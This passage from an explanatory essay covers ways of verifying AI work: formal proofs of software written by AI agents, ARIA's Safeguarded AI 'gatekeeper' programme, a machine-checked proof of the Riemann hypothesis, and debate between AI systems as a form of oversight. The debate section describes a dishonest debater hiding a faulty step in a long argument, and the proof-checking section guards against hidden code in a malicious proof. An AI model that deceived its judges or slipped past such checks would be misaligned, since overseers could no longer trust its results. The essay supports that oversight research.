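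Delgrange proposes that the verifier should track how much evidence supports each part of the model and mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. A related method, *safe policy improvement*, keeps every world model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one under all of them. Other methods block unsafe actions while a policy learns, or train a network to produce a certificate. According to Delgrange, these methods need an accurate model from the start, need the exact equations of the environment, or don't scale to large problems. Delgrange proposes combining them but does not yet have results.

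A specification can also leave out something that matters. A DNA-making machine that provably refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens will still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. For broader aims, such as a chatbot that never gives harmful advice, nobody has a definition of harm precise enough to check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a simple stand-in may stop tracking harm once a strong system optimises for it, but argue that most other approaches to safety also need a precise specification. They suggest starting with tasks that need little specification, such as proving that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, and using AI to find gaps in proposed specifications.

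This is convincing for narrow tasks. For a general assistant, the guarantee will cover a few kinds of disaster and leave ordinary bad behaviour to other methods.

### Verified software

Software suits this approach best, because a computer chip's instructions are almost as exact as the rules of a game. Programmers have long been able to prove that a program meets its specification, but they rarely did because the work was so slow. AI agents have made it much faster.

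In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents wrote about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The estimated average cost was a few dollars per line of verified code. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software in another language and proved it correct. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 claims about the software, such as that it never makes a certain kind of memory error. These proofs are equally valid whoever wrote the code, so engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

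Google DeepMind has applied the method to the encryption in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents wrote exact definitions of how the processor's instructions, its memory and the operating system behave. They then produced 5.3 million lines of Lean to show that the compiled program does what the specification requires, and flagged 1% of the code for people to review. The team checked the machine code itself, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

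The project took four weeks, according to *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* in The Indian Express. The method did not certify older versions of Signal with known flaws, which is some evidence that the specification covers what matters. But the project covered only parts of the protocol, and a DeepMind researcher said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software. Agents drafted much of the specification and the processor definitions as well as the proofs, so people have to check the specification and definitions with particular care. In all three projects, the verifier checked ordinary software, so none of the proofs apply to the AI agents that did the work.

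### A British programme changes direction

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, put the framework into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. His programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 and has £59 million in funding. Its original aim was to show that AI could manage systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build a consensus for releasing powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI does.

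In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that each new commercial model had exceeded his expectations, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would arrive without his help. The £18 million in funding went instead to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, now the programme's director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

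The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects that share £22 million. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA made the change for speed and political reasons, and it hasn't concluded that verifying an AI's actions in the physical world is impossible. Still, the programme has moved from tasks whose world models are hard to write to tasks whose world models are nearly exact. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds ways for people to examine these. AI systems help write the specifications too, and she leaves open how much the approach depends on those systems already being reliable.

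### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody yet understands

The clearest case of people trusting a result before they understand it comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in the field. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, and is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

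A day later, volunteers had confirmed that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how they did it. Each part of their work has a counterpart in the plan for checking a policy.

- The specification is the statement of the hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics written in Lean, where experts had examined it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.
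- The rules are the axioms of logic and mathematics.
- The verifier is a small program that checks each step. The volunteers used several versions by different authors, in different programming languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Two versions come with their own proof that they can't accept a false proof.
- Even a malicious proof had little room to cheat. The volunteers ran the checks on a plain copy of the proof's steps, where hidden code in the original files couldn't interfere.

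We can now know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet fully explain why. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The proof is far too long for any person to read, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mathematicians expect to spend months extracting its ideas, so understanding may still follow, as it partly did when Roycroft studied the table for two bishops against a knight.

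A theorem is unusually easy to certify because its statement is short, experts had agreed on that statement long before the proof, and the axioms don't change. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes medical advice good, and a policy that acts in the world needs its world model to stay accurate for as long as it acts.

### Debate

When nobody can write an exact specification, a person has to judge the result. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed helping the judge by having two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. Each system tries to expose the other's mistakes, and the person decides which one won.

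Go shows why this could work. A judge who can't tell which side is winning in a complicated position can still count the score at the end. If two strong players play on from that position, the judge follows only one line of play, which in the five-move chess example is one out of 2.8 × 10^15. If both players are perfect, the result shows which side was winning, because a player with a better move would have played it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei compare this to a result in complexity theory. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only modest calculation can settle any question that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory.

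The weak point is the assumption of perfect play. Before the ring attacks, two copies of KataGo could have debated a position with a ring and agreed that the doomed stones were safe. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described another problem, from experiments with human debaters, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument with a mistake in it, and the honest one may know the argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step.

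In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4% of digits without a debate and 88.9% when two AI players chose the pixels to reveal. Results with people and language models have been mixed:

- Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text.
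- Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people who couldn't read the text answered 84% of questions correctly after a debate, against 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.
- Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and of weaker language models from 48% to 76%.
- Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate always beat a single adviser assigned a side at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, it helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but gave mixed results on other tasks.

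Debate has helped most clearly in tests where the judge lacks information, so a debater can win by quoting the right passage. In Go, the judge sees the whole board but lacks the ability to calculate, so Go is closer to the tasks where results were mixed.
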